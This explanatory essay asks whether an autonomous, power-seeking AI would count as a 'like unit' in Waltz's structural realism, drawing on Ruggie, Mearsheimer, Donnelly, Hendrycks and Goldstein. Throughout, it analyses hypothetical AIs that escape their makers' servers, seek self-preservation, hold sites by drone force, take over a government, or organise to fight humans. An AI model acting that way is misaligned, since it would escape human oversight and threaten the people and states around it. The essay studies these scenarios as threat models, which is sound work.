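# Whether an autonomous AI would be a like unit under structural realism

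## Structural realism and the kind of AI the question supposes

Structural realism is a theory of international relations. Its central claim is that the absence of any government above states explains much of how they treat one another, whatever their leaders or constitutions are like. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set it out in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. Many scholars call it neorealism, and Waltz uses the two names interchangeably in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*.

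Waltz built structural realism for states, and it is not obvious where the theory would place an AI that sought power for its own ends and took orders from no state. Such an AI might be a unit of the same kind as states, only stronger or weaker. Or it might differ from them so much that its entry would change the structure of the international system. Choosing between these answers requires knowing fairly exactly what Waltz means by structure and what sort of AI is at issue.

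### Why structure and not character

Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation before Waltz, looked for the causes of conflict in people. He named the desire for scarce goods as one root, but Waltz reads him as drawn more to the idea that human beings are born with evil in them. Waltz thinks human nature is the wrong place to look, and Ruggie (1983) explains his reasoning in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a long review of Waltz's book. Nations change their form and purpose, armies replace their weapons, and alliances form and break up, yet the same sorts of outcome recur. If the traits of particular states explained these outcomes, the outcomes should change when the traits do. Since they don't, Waltz infers that there is a cause at the level of the whole system. He calls the attempt to understand a whole by studying its parts "reductionist" and spends about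 a third of the book attacking it.

Ruggie traces this way of thinking to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that elements in combination can produce phenomena that none of them has alone. Enough cars on one road will produce a traffic jam, for example, even though no driver wants one and nothing in the drivers' characters explains it. Waltz thinks of the international system in much the same way. States produce it by pursuing their own interests, and once it exists, it can make the results of their actions differ from what they intended.

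Theorists define structure in different ways. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, whom Ruggie compares with Waltz, also explains nations by the whole to which they belong, but for him that whole is the capitalist world economy, in which unequal exchange links a rich core to a poorer periphery. Waltz puts authority first, meaning who may command whom. An AI could therefore transform the world economy without changing anything that Waltz counts as political structure.

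The theory also explains less than many readers expect. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, points out that Waltz does not assume states are rational. Waltz thinks governments often blunder, largely because domestic politics interferes with sound strategy, and that they usually suffer for it. He therefore claims to explain international outcomes, such as why balances of power keep forming, and leaves a given state's foreign policy or the outbreak of a given war to other theories. Mearsheimer doubts that a theory can explain outcomes separately from states' actions. He argues that the actions of the great powers largely determine the outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict the actions is unlikely to predict the outcomes reliably. Waltz holds that balances form whether or not states want them to, which would make each state's motives less important than Mearsheimer supposes.

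If Waltz is right about the limits of his own theory, it cannot predict what a particular AI would do. At most, it can explain what would tend to happen in a system that included one. Mearsheimer, however, finds in the theory a "baseline" for how states would act if they reasoned well about their survival. An AI that calculated better than governments do, and cared about the same things, might come closer to that baseline than most great powers ever have.

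### The three components of structure

Waltz describes a political structure by its ordering principle, by the differentiation of its units, and by the distribution of capabilities among them.

The ordering principle concerns authority. In a hierarchy, some units have the right to command and others have a duty to obey. An office manager may tell a clerk which file to finish first, and the clerk owes obedience because of the posts the two hold, even if the clerk is cleverer or stronger. Under anarchy, there is no authority above the units that can command or protect them. A group of friends choosing a restaurant is in roughly this position on that one matter. None of them may order the others to go anywhere, yet they usually agree on a place. The comparison is limited, since the police would still come if the friends fought, while states have no police to protect them. But it does show that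 anarchy in Waltz's sense is not disorder. States under anarchy can and do collaborate. Ruggie explains that collaboration is one of the means by which they pursue their interests, and that anarchy strongly conditions the forms it can take.

Self-help means that a unit must provide for its own security because it cannot rely on anyone else to do so. A farm household beyond the reach of any fire brigade keeps its own pump and water tank, since its neighbours might help put out a fire but it cannot count on them. Waltz sees states as being in a similar position with regard to armed attack. He assumes that they want at least to survive, and reasons that if they cannot count on each other for help, each will try to be able to look after itself. A state can do this through internal efforts, such as enlarging its economy or army, or external ones, such as strengthening its own alliance or weakening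 an opposing one.

Differentiation is the division of labour among the units. A court, a parliament and an army do different work, so a description of a state's political structure has to include those differences. Waltz drops this component when he describes the structure of the international system. He argues that states are "like units" because self-help presses them to take on the same tasks, and a feature that does not vary between units adds nothing to the description.

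States differ in how well they can perform those tasks, and this variation is the distribution of capabilities. A superpower and a small republic both keep an army, but only the superpower's is strong enough to worry its neighbours. Waltz looks mainly at how many units count as great powers, or poles, much as an economist asks how many firms dominate a market. He regards the Second World War as the only war in modern history to have changed the system by changing that number, since it left two great powers where there had been several. He also thinks two is the best number. He calls a system stable if it has no system-wide wars, and he expects stability to be greatest when there are the fewest great powers, short of a universal empire, which would end international politics.

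Ruggie reads Waltz as intending the components to be layers of causation. The ordering principle is the deepest, and observers can know it only through its effects. Differentiation, where there is any, works within the limits set by the ordering principle. The distribution of capabilities is nearest the surface, and it enlarges or modifies the opportunities and constraints that the deeper layers create. Ruggie thinks Waltz does not succeed in building this layered model, but the intention explains why Waltz treats a change from anarchy to hierarchy as much more serious than the rise or fall of a great power.

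Once Waltz has set differentiation aside, international structure can change only through a change in the ordering principle or in the distribution of capabilities. If an autonomous AI were a like unit, its entry could be a familiar type of event, comparable to the rise of a new power. If it performed different tasks from states, differentiation would have to return to the description of structure, and the theory would need to account for the effects of a division of labour that Waltz never had to consider.

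### How much power a state should want

Structural realists agree that states rely on self-help, but they disagree about how much power such states should seek. This disagreement affects what it would mean for an AI to behave "like a state".

Waltz is the usual example of a defensive realist. In Mearsheimer's summary, Waltz's states want to be somewhat more powerful than their likely rivals, because this improves their chances of survival without guaranteeing it. They should not seek hegemony, or domination of their region or the world, because a state that gains too much power alarms the others, which join together and stop it. Waltz recommends an "appropriate amount of power" and says that the first concern of states is to keep the position they have. A threatened state should therefore balance, which means arming itself or allying with others to check the stronger power. He considers bandwagoning,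 or joining the stronger power in return for a share of the spoils, a mistake because the stronger power takes the larger share and becomes more dangerous.

Mearsheimer is the leading offensive realist, chiefly because of his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). The National Interest's *The Best Defense* uses the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisfice" to explain how defensive and offensive realists differ. Defensive realists think that states satisfice, struggling for power until they feel reasonably secure, while offensive realists think that states maximize their power until they have something like hegemony.

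Mearsheimer's case for continuing to seek power, as Gowan presents it in *A Calculus of Power*, rests largely on uncertainty. No state can know what margin of power over its neighbours would keep it safe, or foresee what a rival will be capable of in ten or twenty years. A state that stopped at "enough" would be risking its survival on a guess. Only predominance removes the doubt, so even a very strong state cannot safely stop short of it.

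Historical cases support both sides. Imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all tried to dominate their regions and met with ruin, as a defensive realist would expect. But Bismarck's Prussia started three wars between 1864 and 1870 and emerged as Germany, a more powerful state. Mearsheimer remarks that Waltz praises Bismarck's caution after 1870 but says nothing about those wars. The record seems too mixed to settle the matter, and it covers only states. Mearsheimer himself thinks global domination is practically out of reach, because armies cannot easily cross an ocean and take another great power's territory. An AI already running on machines on several continents might not face that obstacle in the same form, although it would still have to keep the machines safe.

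"State-like behaviour" therefore has no single meaning for an AI. Mearsheimer would consider an AI that took whatever it could a normal great power, while Waltz would consider it a reckless one and expect other powers to combine against it.

### What counts as an autonomous AI

In this report, an autonomous AI is a single coherent agent that pursues its own goals, commands resources, and obeys no state or company. The agent is hypothetical, and one can ask how structural realism would treat it without predicting that anyone will build it.

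The AI's goals are its own in that no outside party can revise them at will. They could be anything, such as proving theorems or owning the sea bed. Its resources would include computing hardware and electricity, and probably money, machines and people willing to work for pay. A program that had escaped its makers and was running unnoticed on somebody else's server would not qualify, because the owner could take back everything it commanded by shutting down the server. Under this supposition, the AI could be about as weak as a microstate or strong enough to be a pole.

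Most systems that engineers call autonomous don't meet the condition that nobody can command the AI. A drone that picks its own targets belongs to an air force, and in Waltz's theory it is part of a state's capabilities, like a tank. A trading program that runs for months without supervision is still under a firm's control. Governments might well still claim legal authority over the supposed AI, especially over any part of it on their soil, but by assumption they cannot make it obey.

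The question also assumes that the AI is one agent. It may run on thousands of machines in many countries, perhaps as many copies, but the copies share the same goals and carry out one plan. Scholars of world politics make a similar simplification when they write that France wants something, although French ministries quarrel and governments fall. Nobody knows whether the simplification would be safer for an AI than for a state. If the copies developed different goals and bargained or fought with one another, there would be several units to classify instead of one, and the relations among them would themselves be anarchic or hierarchic.

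### Behaving like a state and being the same kind of unit

The statement that a powerful AI "would be just another great power" conflates two claims. One is that the AI would behave as states do in the same position, arming, forming alliances, balancing against other powers and mistrusting them. The other is that it would be the same kind of unit as a state, which in Waltz's theory means that it would take on the same tasks, whatever it is made of.

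Suppose the AI runs mostly in data centres in one country, whose government threatens to cut the power. The AI builds a second site abroad with its own generators, stockpiles spare chips, and makes a mutual aid pact with a rival government. Waltz would call the second site and the spare chips internal balancing, and the pact external balancing. The AI behaves much like a state, but it has no citizens, runs no courts, and polices no streets. If such tasks are part of what makes states like units, the AI is a different kind of unit despite its similar behaviour.

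An AI could also perform a state's tasks without sharing a state's aim of survival. For example, an AI might seize a small island and collect taxes, keep order and guard the coast there, with the sole goal of completing a ten-year experiment. When the ten years are up, it would let anyone take over the island. A neighbouring government that expected it to resist at that point, as almost any state would, would be wrong.

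Waltz's premises allow something to behave like a state without being the same kind of thing. As Ruggie reports them, balance-of-power politics requires only an anarchic order and units that wish to survive. Neither requirement involves territory or population. So seeing an AI balance would be some evidence that it faced anarchy and wanted to survive, but very little evidence that it was the same kind of thing as a state. Waltz does connect conduct and kind in another way, since he thinks that self-help presses units to become alike in their tasks. But he was thinking of states, which already have a great deal in common, and the pressure might work differently on an AI that shares little with them at the start.

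How much of structural realism would still apply after an autonomous AI entered the international system depends on what kind of unit the AI is, as well as on how it behaves. Replying to critics who thought realism obsolete, Waltz concedes in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it contemplated have changed, and then asks which changes would be deep enough to matter. A new power that behaved strangely would not have troubled him much, because he already allowed for a lot of strange behaviour by states. A lasting division of labour between states and something else would be harder for him to accommodate, because his two-part account of international structure assumes that no such division exists.

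## What makes units alike, and how an AI compares

Waltz's like units are alike in their tasks, so whether an autonomous AI would be one depends on which tasks he means and why he thinks self-help pressures every state to take them on. It also depends on whether having the same tasks is what makes units alike, which some of his critics deny.

### Why self-help makes states alike

Waltz contrasts life inside a state with relations between states. Inside a state, people and regions can specialize. A mining town can give up growing food because the farmers who supply it live under the same government, which keeps roads open and enforces contracts. As Ruggie explains the argument, economic competition at home takes place within a collaborative political framework, so an elaborate division of labour benefits the whole country. Between states, no authority regulates the effects of mutual dependence.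 A country that bought all its ammunition from a neighbour would save money in most years, but it might lose a war if the neighbour stopped selling. States therefore try to do for themselves whatever they could not safely leave to others. Since they all face this danger, they all take on much the same work.

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz lists the ordinary tasks of government that states share. Each state has agencies to make, carry out and interpret laws, to raise revenue, and to defend the country. Each also supplies most of the food, housing and transport that its citizens use. Ruggie notes how closely this follows Durkheim, who distinguished two ways a society can hold together. In a complex society, people need one another because they do different jobs. Waltz's international system is of the other type, a segmental society, whose parts resemble one another, like similar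 villages in a district, and depend on one another much less.

Waltz's argument allows for trade. He claims only that countries specialize much less among themselves than regions do within a country, and that trade and foreign investment mattered less to the great powers of the 1970s than to those before the First World War. Economists can object that countries now specialize within industries, with one making engines and another gearboxes. Ruggie expects Waltz to answer that such trade ties firms together more than it ties states together. So a state can import something important and still be a like unit. It would stop being one only if it handed over a whole task and relied on someone else to perform it.

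Waltz also calls states sovereign, by which he means that a state "decides for itself how it will cope with its internal and external problems". It need not be free to do as it pleases. A small country that adopts its neighbour's currency because its own has collapsed may have no other sensible option, but it is still sovereign because its own government made the decision. A province on which the national government imposed the same currency would not be sovereign, even if its people were happy with the result.

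States that meet this description can differ greatly inside, and Waltz expects those in similar positions to behave similarly "despite their internal differences". He counts monarchies and republics equally as states. An AI would be a harder case for this view than any monarchy has been, because it might have no society inside it.

### What separates one unit from another

Ruggie argues that Waltz misread the word "differentiation". In sociology, he says, it refers to the basis on which a system divides into separate parts, while Waltz takes it to mean that the parts differ from one another. Two hypothetical villages illustrate the distinction. In one, each family owns a fenced farm and can exclude everyone else. In the other, one family may plough a strip of land, another may graze cows there after the harvest, and a third may gather wood along its edge. Every family in both villages might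 do the same mixture of work, so Waltz would find no differentiation in either. But the villages divide their land on different principles, and they would probably have different disputes as a result.

Medieval Europe resembled the village of overlapping rights. A lord held his land, or fief, on condition that he met certain obligations, and several people commonly had title to the same land. The right to judge and administer the inhabitants belonged to the lord personally. Rulers in different territories were often each other's vassals for different parts of their lands. Ruggie repeats the historian Joseph Strayer's example of a king of France who sends three letters on the same day. The first goes to the count of Flanders, his unruly vassal. The second goes to the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Holy Roman Empire who draws a pension from the French king. The third goes to the king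 of Sicily, a sovereign ruler who belongs to the French royal house. It is hard to say which of these letters count as foreign policy. As late as 1547, Francis I of France had four secretaries of state, each responsible for one quarter of the kingdom and for relations with the foreign states on that side.

Cities, trade associations, commercial leagues and even universities also counted as legitimate political actors for some purposes. Any of them might receive the right to send an embassy, depending on its social standing and the business at hand.

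Modern states are more like the fenced farms. Each claims sole public authority within its borders, much as the owner of private property claims the right to keep others out. Ruggie holds that "sovereignty" properly refers to this system of mutual exclusion. He finds Waltz's definition unhelpful because it describes a single state's independence and leaves out the relation among states that makes exclusive authority legitimate. In 1758, the jurist Emer de Vattel gave the most widely accepted justification for that relation. He argued that the community of states exists to maintain the order that lets each member exist separately.

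The change from one arrangement to the other is hard for Waltz's theory to explain. He classes medieval Europe as an anarchy because neither pope nor emperor could command everyone, so the ordering principle was the same before and after. The distribution of capabilities can hardly account for the whole difference. Waltz leaves only these two components in his description of international structure, and Ruggie concludes that a theory built on them cannot even describe what he considers the most important contextual change in international politics in a thousand years.

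He also thinks the missing component affects how units deal with one another. Waltz says that collaboration under anarchy involves an exchange of considerations, in which each side gives something for what it gets. In the medieval system, the parties measured what they owed partly by each other's dignity and rank, whereas modern states expect rough equivalence in quantity. Both periods were anarchic, so anarchy cannot explain the difference.

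Waltz could reply that the medieval units changed from fiefs into states while the anarchy among them remained. He made a similar argument when liberal writers claimed that growing interdependence had made sovereignty less relevant. As Ruggie reports it, Waltz answered that this concerned the units and had no place in a theory of the system. Some evidence supports extending this argument to the Middle Ages. Papal claims to supremacy over Europe's rulers provoked something very like balancing, and Strayer thinks they helped create the modern idea of the state.

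But the defence creates a problem for Waltz, because his theory requires him to count the great powers in a system. To do that, he must be able to say where one unit stops and the next begins, and which soldiers and revenues belong to each. If a nobleman owes troops to one king and draws a pension from another, it is not clear whose capabilities should include his castles. The principle that separates units has to be settled before anyone can measure the distribution of capabilities among them, which is good evidence that the principle belongs to the structure. An AI with equipment spread across other states' territory would raise the same difficulty.

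### Whether the units already divide the work

Jack Donnelly, a political scientist at the University of Denver, makes a more direct attack. He thinks that the units of an anarchic system do perform different functions, and that the present system shows this. In *Functional Differentiation and Distribution of Capabilities* (2023), he points out that states do things that nonstate actors do not, and that great powers perform managerial functions that lesser powers do not. The Red Cross, for instance, visits prisoners of war on both sides of a conflict, which neither army could do as credibly. Only the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its decisions.

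Donnelly thinks Waltz overlooks all this because he concentrates on how similar the great powers are. A visitor who watched only the surgeons in a hospital would make the same mistake if he concluded that hospitals have no division of labour because the surgeons' work was similar.

Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, applies Waltz's three components to three simple anarchic systems: Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which individuals live without government; immediate-return forager societies, whose members eat what they gather soon afterwards and store little; and great-power systems. He argues that the components cannot describe any of them accurately. They describe great-power systems especially badly, since Waltz treats these as lacking hierarchy even though states rank above other actors and great powers rank above other states. Donnelly adds that counting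 the great powers is about as useful as describing a society's distribution of wealth by its number of billionaires.

Waltz can answer part of this. He already expects great powers to manage some of the system's affairs, especially when there are few of them, but he attributes this to their strength. In his view, the only differences of function among states are those that relative capabilities impose. If Brazil became as strong as the United States, it could presumably manage the same affairs. The surgeons in the hospital are different, because a porter does not become a surgeon by growing stronger. Waltz also accepts that nonstate actors exist, but he defines the structure by its major actors, as an economist might describe the car industry without mentioning people who build kit cars at home.

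That second answer works only while the nonstate actors are minor. It could not justify leaving an AI as strong as a great power out of the description. Either the AI would take on the same tasks as states, or the system's major units would differ in function, which Waltz says they do not. Donnelly's examples may not refute Waltz as things stand, but they show how much his account depends on all the strong actors being states.

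Donnelly (2009), in *Rethinking political structures*, replaces Waltz's description of structure with one that has five elements. Three are kinds of differentiation: vertical differentiation ranks the units, horizontal differentiation divides them into segments without ranking them, and unit differentiation gives certain types of actor a privileged status. The other two are norms and institutions, and technology and geography. Unit differentiation is the most directly relevant to an AI. Governments now reserve full membership of the United Nations for states, and they could continue to do so however powerful an AI became. The AI might then do everything a state does and still lack a state's standing. Waltz's description does not include this kind of difference.

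### The realist case for ignoring the kind of unit

Some realists would consider this inquiry irrelevant because they hold that anarchy is enough to produce power politics, whatever kind of unit is involved. Scholars often attribute this position to Mearsheimer, and it fits his emphasis on uncertainty, since a city or an empire has as much reason as a modern state to worry about what its neighbours will be able to do in ten years. Realists have never been strict about what counts as a unit. In *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, Keohane lists the assumptions that realists have shared since Thucydides and gives the units as "states (or city-states)". Thucydides explained the Peloponnesian War by the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Readers have had little trouble applying this explanation to modern powers, even though neither city much resembled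 a modern state.

Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, puts this indifference into mathematics. An agent in his model is an individual, or a collection of individuals presumed to act in concert. It has some amount of power, and in each period it keeps part of that power and spends the rest on helping or harming others. He assumes that destruction is easier than construction. With the values he uses, a unit of power spent on helping another agent adds two units to the recipient, a unit spent on attack removes three units from the victim, and each agent keeps nine-tenths of its power for itself. An agent's power in the next period is therefore:

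what it keeps + 2 × what others spend on helping it − 3 × what others spend on attacking it

Suppose a state and an AI each have 100 units, of which they keep 90 and spend 10. If they help each other, both finish with 110. If they attack each other, both finish with 60. If the AI attacks while the state helps, the AI finishes with 110 and the state with 60. Swapping the labels "state" and "AI" would not change the arithmetic.

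The agents' preferences are just as general. Poulshock sets each agent's utility equal to its own power, raised to an exponent a little above 2, divided by the sum of the squares of everyone's power. Agents therefore want to grow, and they want their rivals to be weak and divided. Five rivals with 1 unit each add 5 to the sum of squares, while a single rival with 5 units adds 25, so an agent prefers the five small ones. Poulshock also ranks arrangements of three equal agents by how well they suit one of them. In the best arrangement, the other two fight each other. The worst include those in which the other two are allies and attack that agent.

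None of this shows that the kind of unit is irrelevant, because that is an assumption of the model. Every agent has the same preferences, and an attack does the same damage whoever suffers it. Poulshock says he chose his values because they seemed to produce the behaviour he wanted. Suppose the AI could restore a wrecked data centre from copies held elsewhere, so that each unit of attack reduced its power by 1 unit instead of 3. After a round of mutual attack, it would have 80 units and the state 60, and war would be somewhat less unattractive to it. Waltz could call this a difference in capability and leave his theory unchanged. He could not do so if the two agents wanted different things, and an AI need not want what states want, including survival.

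Even if the indifferent realist is right about conduct, the AI may not perform the same tasks as a state, and its authority may not stop where a state's begins. The dispute between Waltz and his critics is about tasks and the limits of authority.

### Three tests of likeness

These arguments suggest three tests for whether something is a like unit. The self-direction test, from Waltz's idea of sovereignty, requires the unit to decide for itself how to cope with its problems. The shared-tasks test, from his argument about self-help, requires it to do the work that states do. The exclusive-territory test, from Ruggie, requires it to be separate from others in the way that states are, with sole authority over some area. A realist who cared only about anarchy would require only self-direction.

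The three tests are separate, which is easy to forget because states regularly pass all of them. A British colony in 1900 had courts, taxes and borders, but London could overrule its government, so it lacked self-direction. A medieval commercial league might make its own decisions and send its own ambassadors without having sole authority over much land. An AI could also pass only some of the tests.

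Suppose an AI controls three data centres, the two power plants that supply them, and several thousand armed drones. The sites are in two countries, whose governments have so far failed to retake them. The AI earns money to cover its expenses by selling computing time to customers abroad. It has no population. The technicians it hires are citizens of the two countries and live away from the sites.

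#### Self-direction

The AI passes this test almost by definition, since it obeys no state or company. Others can still constrain it. For example, it may need new chips from a manufacturer that insists on inspecting its sites, and it may agree because it has no other supplier. Like the country with the collapsed currency, it would still be making its own choice, though an unpleasant one. But if the manufacturer could use a hidden feature of the chips to rewrite the AI's plans, the AI would no longer decide for itself and would fail the test.

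Self-direction is not a demanding test, since a hermit in an unmapped forest also decides for himself how to cope with his problems. It separates units from parts of other units, such as provinces or government departments, but does not show whether two units are of the same kind.

#### Shared tasks

Whether an autonomous AI is a like unit depends largely on whether one describes a task by its purpose or by how states carry it out.

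| Task | Described by its purpose | Described as states carry it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | Passes: the drones protect the sites | Passes: the AI commands an organized armed force |
| Supply | Passes in part: the AI generates its own electricity but buys its chips | Fails: it has no citizens to feed, house or transport |
| Revenue | Passes: it earns money and pays for what it needs | Unclear: it sells things, as some states do, but taxes nobody |
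| Law | Passes in part: it makes and enforces rules for people on its sites | Fails: it has no resident public to govern |
| Courts | Unclear: its copies share one set of goals and may have no disputes | Fails: it judges nobody's quarrels |

Descriptions of an AI raising revenue can be misleading. A government raises revenue when it brings in something it did not already hold, usually by taking it from people who would have preferred to keep it. If it moves money from schools to the army, it only changes its budget. An AI that moves a fifth of its processors from proving theorems to controlling drones is also budgeting, because the processors have no private owners. This could be mistaken for taxation because computing power is the nearest thing the AI has to wealth. Selling computing time abroad does bring in something new, much as an oil state sells oil to pay its soldiers.

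The answer would change if the AI's copies held their own computing power and could refuse to give it up. Collecting a share from each copy would then be much like taxation. But the copies would also start to look like citizens or separate powers, and the AI would no longer clearly be one agent.

Similarly, a rule is a law only for someone who might disobey it, so copies that share all their goals would not need a criminal code. The visiting technicians, however, might disobey. The AI can tell them which rooms to stay out of, as any factory owner can, but it enforces the rule with its own drones, whereas a factory owner would call the police. Enforcing its own rules by its own force makes the AI more like a state than a factory is, even though the technicians live under someone else's government.

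The choice between the descriptions depends on why Waltz expected states to have tasks in common. Self-help gives a unit reason to do for itself whatever it could not safely leave to others. For the AI, that plainly includes defence and electricity, and it would include making chips if the AI could manage it. It would not include running courts or schools. A state has reason to keep its courts working because unsettled quarrels weaken a country, and this reason depends on having people to govern. Some tasks on Waltz's list therefore seem to follow from anarchy alone, and others from anarchy together with a population, which he never needed to mention because every state has one.

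Ruggie gives another reason not to treat the list as fixed, which is that the range of state activity varies between periods. He contrasts the free-market states of the late nineteenth century with those after 1945, which intervened more in their economies. A government that gave up much of that intervention today would still be a state. But a power that governed no society would be well outside this range, even if we called it a very small government.

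The tasks can also be described too broadly. If they are "obtaining supplies", "keeping internal order" and "guarding against attack", then both a shipping company and a beehive perform them, and Waltz would have explained nothing by saying that states are alike in that sense. The company can be ruled out because it relies on other people's navies and courts, and so has not taken on the whole task of protecting itself. The beehive is harder to exclude, except by stipulating that the units must be political. The tasks that follow from anarchy are therefore a fair basis for comparison as long as the unit performs those tasks, and not just something that can be described in similar words.

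On that basis, the AI shares the tasks that anarchy imposes but lacks those that come with governing people. That lack alone would not create a division of labour. If the AI runs no schools, no state has to run schools on its behalf, and no state relies on it for anything. A division of labour would arise if governments closed their own data centres and let the AI process their taxes in return for guaranteed supplies of chips, because each side would then perform a task the other had given up. Waltz would expect governments to avoid this bargain for the same reason he expects them to make their own ammunition, but if they accepted it, he would have to admit that major units had become functionally different.

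#### Exclusive territory

The AI appears to have exclusive control of the three sites, because its drones keep everyone else out, but the sites lie inside two states that still claim them. Physical control is not enough to create a border in Ruggie's sense, because modern sovereignty depends on states recognizing one another's separate domains, and neither host government recognizes the AI's. If the governments gave up their claims, or if the AI moved its machines to an island that no state wanted, it would come much closer to meeting Ruggie's standard.

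A government might come to tolerate the AI's data centres much as states tolerate embassies. When European states first claimed exclusive authority over their territory, they found that they could communicate only by tolerating what the historian Garrett Mattingly called "little islands of alien sovereignty". But an embassy is there with the host's consent, and it represents a state with territory of its own elsewhere, whereas the AI would have no home country.

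An AI that rented its machines would fail more clearly. Suppose it ran on ordinary commercial servers in thirty countries, and each government had decided that evicting it was not worthwhile. In each country, the government would police the building, a company would own the equipment, and the AI would control what the equipment did. A technician there would owe obedience to the government as a citizen and to the company as an employee, and would take daily instructions from the AI. This overlapping authority has more in common with a medieval fief than with a modern state, which has exclusive authority over its territory.

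## Whether an AI would stand under anarchy, as states do

Existing AI systems run on companies' servers, and a company is subject to the law of every country it operates in. Engineers decide what a system may do, managers can overrule the engineers, and a government can overrule the managers. In Waltz's terms, the AI is at the bottom of a hierarchy. The tests of likeness were based on the opposite assumption, that nobody could command the AI.

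A 2026 dispute illustrated this hierarchy. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from British government testers until American officials had reviewed them. The dispute was among two governments and two companies, over the models.

The same hierarchy protects an AI, if only as property. Someone who smashes a company's servers commits a crime, and the police will respond. Self-help would apply to the AI only if it lost this protection and nobody could command it. One could happen without the other. An AI that escaped from its company would lose its protection at once, but governments would still try to catch it and might succeed.

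An AI would not leave a state's hierarchy just by being powerful. Waltz considers nuclear weapons the greatest change within states in modern history, yet he argues that international politics remained a self-help system after their invention. An AI that stayed under a government's command would be similar, however destructive it was. It would change how the state that owned it provided for its own security, but it would not be a new unit in the system.

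### The conditions that would place an AI as states are placed

Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2025 textbook, asks what would put an AI in the position of a state. He takes the assumptions from which structural realists derive competition for power and asks whether each could be true of an AI. There are five conditions:

- The AI aims to preserve itself.
- No higher authority protects it.
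- Others can harm it.
- It is rational and has long-term goals.
- It cannot be certain what other agents intend.

Hendrycks concludes that when all five conditions hold, AI systems would be in much the same position as nations that seek power for security. He adds that the conditions may not always hold.

Self-preservation concerns what the AI wants, whereas the other conditions mostly concern its situation and abilities. The easiest of these to meet is that others can harm the AI. Hackers could corrupt or delete it, and even an AI with copies in forty places could lose most of its computing power. But Hendrycks slightly changes the realist assumption here, because he describes states as able to inflict harm and AIs as able to suffer it. An AI that could be harmed but could harm nobody would have reason to fear others without giving them reason to fear it, whereas rivalry between states involves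 fear on both sides. An autonomous AI would therefore need some means of attack before states had to treat it as they treat each other, though skill at hacking might be enough.

Rationality and long-term goals are less certain. Hendrycks says only that designers often aim for both. On this point, his version of the theory is closer to Mearsheimer's than to Waltz's. How far ahead an agent plans probably matters more than how well it reasons. An AI whose only task ends on Friday has no use for a power station that will take three years to build, and no reason to worry about which country will be strongest in ten years.

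An AI and a government would find it hard to avoid uncertainty about each other's intentions. Even if the AI understood every minister perfectly, it could not know who would win the next election. Between two AIs, the uncertainty might be smaller than it is between states. Hendrycks suggests that research on transparency could let AIs verify each other's intentions, and that research on control could let them make credible promises not to attack. Governments cannot inspect each other's intentions in this way. But an autonomous AI would have to agree to be inspected, and it might refuse because the inspector would also learn its weaknesses.

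An AI could meet all these conditions except the lack of a protector and still be nothing like a state. Suppose a bank's AI wants to keep running, plans decades ahead, worries about hackers and cannot tell what the bank's competitors intend. It still does what the bank tells it, and the bank can call the police. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether there is a higher authority.

### Four situations without a protector

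Hendrycks gives four examples of how an AI might end up without a protector. It might be outside the control of any company or government, it might be working for criminals, its company or the society around it might collapse, or it might be advising political leaders or helping to run an army.

An AI that worked for criminals could not ask officials for help without endangering itself, so Hendrycks thinks it might gather power, as crime syndicates do. But a group can practise self-help without being under anarchy. Smugglers guard their own warehouse because they cannot report a theft, yet the government still claims authority over them and can often enforce it. States such as France have no government above them that can do this.

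Collapse could take several forms. If a competitor ruined the company that owned an AI, a court would normally pass the company's assets to its creditors, and the AI would get a new owner. In a world war or an extremely lethal pandemic, the courts and the police might stop working too. Hendrycks thinks that AIs in this situation might break out of the servers that humans control and spread across the internet. They would then be outside anyone's control, as in his first example. But a disaster bad enough to remove the police might also stop the power stations, and the AIs couldn't run without electricity.

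The military example seems to me to involve a different kind of power-seeking. Hendrycks says that AIs in these roles would seek power for the same reasons that states do today. An admiral may spend his career trying to make his country stronger at sea because nobody else will protect it, but he has superiors, a salary and a pension, so only the country is under anarchy. An AI that advised him would be in the same position as long as it obeyed. If it stopped obeying and took over the government, the system would still contain the same number of units, one of which would have a new ruler. Who rules a state matters little in Waltz's theory, so even this might not count as a change in structure.

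That leaves the AI outside anyone's control. Hendrycks points out that it would not necessarily have rights and would have to secure its own survival. But an actor without rights can still have a superior. A stateless refugee, for example, may have few rights anywhere but is still subject to the government of whatever country he is in. The AI would be under anarchy only if governments tried and failed to regain control of it, or gave up trying.

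### How strong it would have to be

An AI that no government could command might still not change Waltz's description of the international system. He defines structure by the system's major actors, so he argues in *Theory of International Politics* that a theory denying states their central role would be needed only if nonstate actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, not just a few minor states.

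This is a high threshold. The AI imagined earlier, with its three data centres and several thousand drones, might hold off the army of a small republic. It would have no protector and would have to practise self-help, but Waltz could describe the international system without mentioning the AI.

The threshold marks the point at which Waltz's theory would have to change. It may seem unfair, because a tiny state counts as a unit without rivalling anybody, but tiny states, like AIs below the threshold, do not define the structure. An AI could begin to feel the pressures of self-help before it reached the threshold, while it was still quite weak.

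### Two routes to an organized AI party

Many AI systems acting together might reach this threshold sooner than one acting alone. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein addresses the objection that AIs without a government could not coordinate well enough to fight a war against humans. He replies that they might form a government, and that they could fight even without one.

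The route to a government begins with small joint actions, such as strikes at companies that employ AI workers. The AIs might then pool resources for shared benefits, such as research into improving AI capabilities, and adopt voting rules for joint decisions. Goldstein thinks online polls and digital currencies would help. Next, the AIs would pay for a police force to defend ordinary AIs from rogue humans and rogue AIs, and the force might grow until it could resist a small state. The AIs could then tax other AIs and threaten force against any that refused to pay. A very large AI corporation might gain comparable power without going through all these steps.

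Most of this route lies inside existing hierarchies. AIs that go on strike still belong to their employer, who can replace them, and a government can close their bank accounts. Forming a police force would take the AIs outside those hierarchies, because they would then rely on one another for protection instead of on a state. Governments would be most likely to prevent this step, since few of them tolerate private armies. If the AIs succeeded anyway, their group would be more like a state than a single autonomous AI is, because it could tax and police its members and perhaps judge their disputes, tasks for which a single AI has no use.

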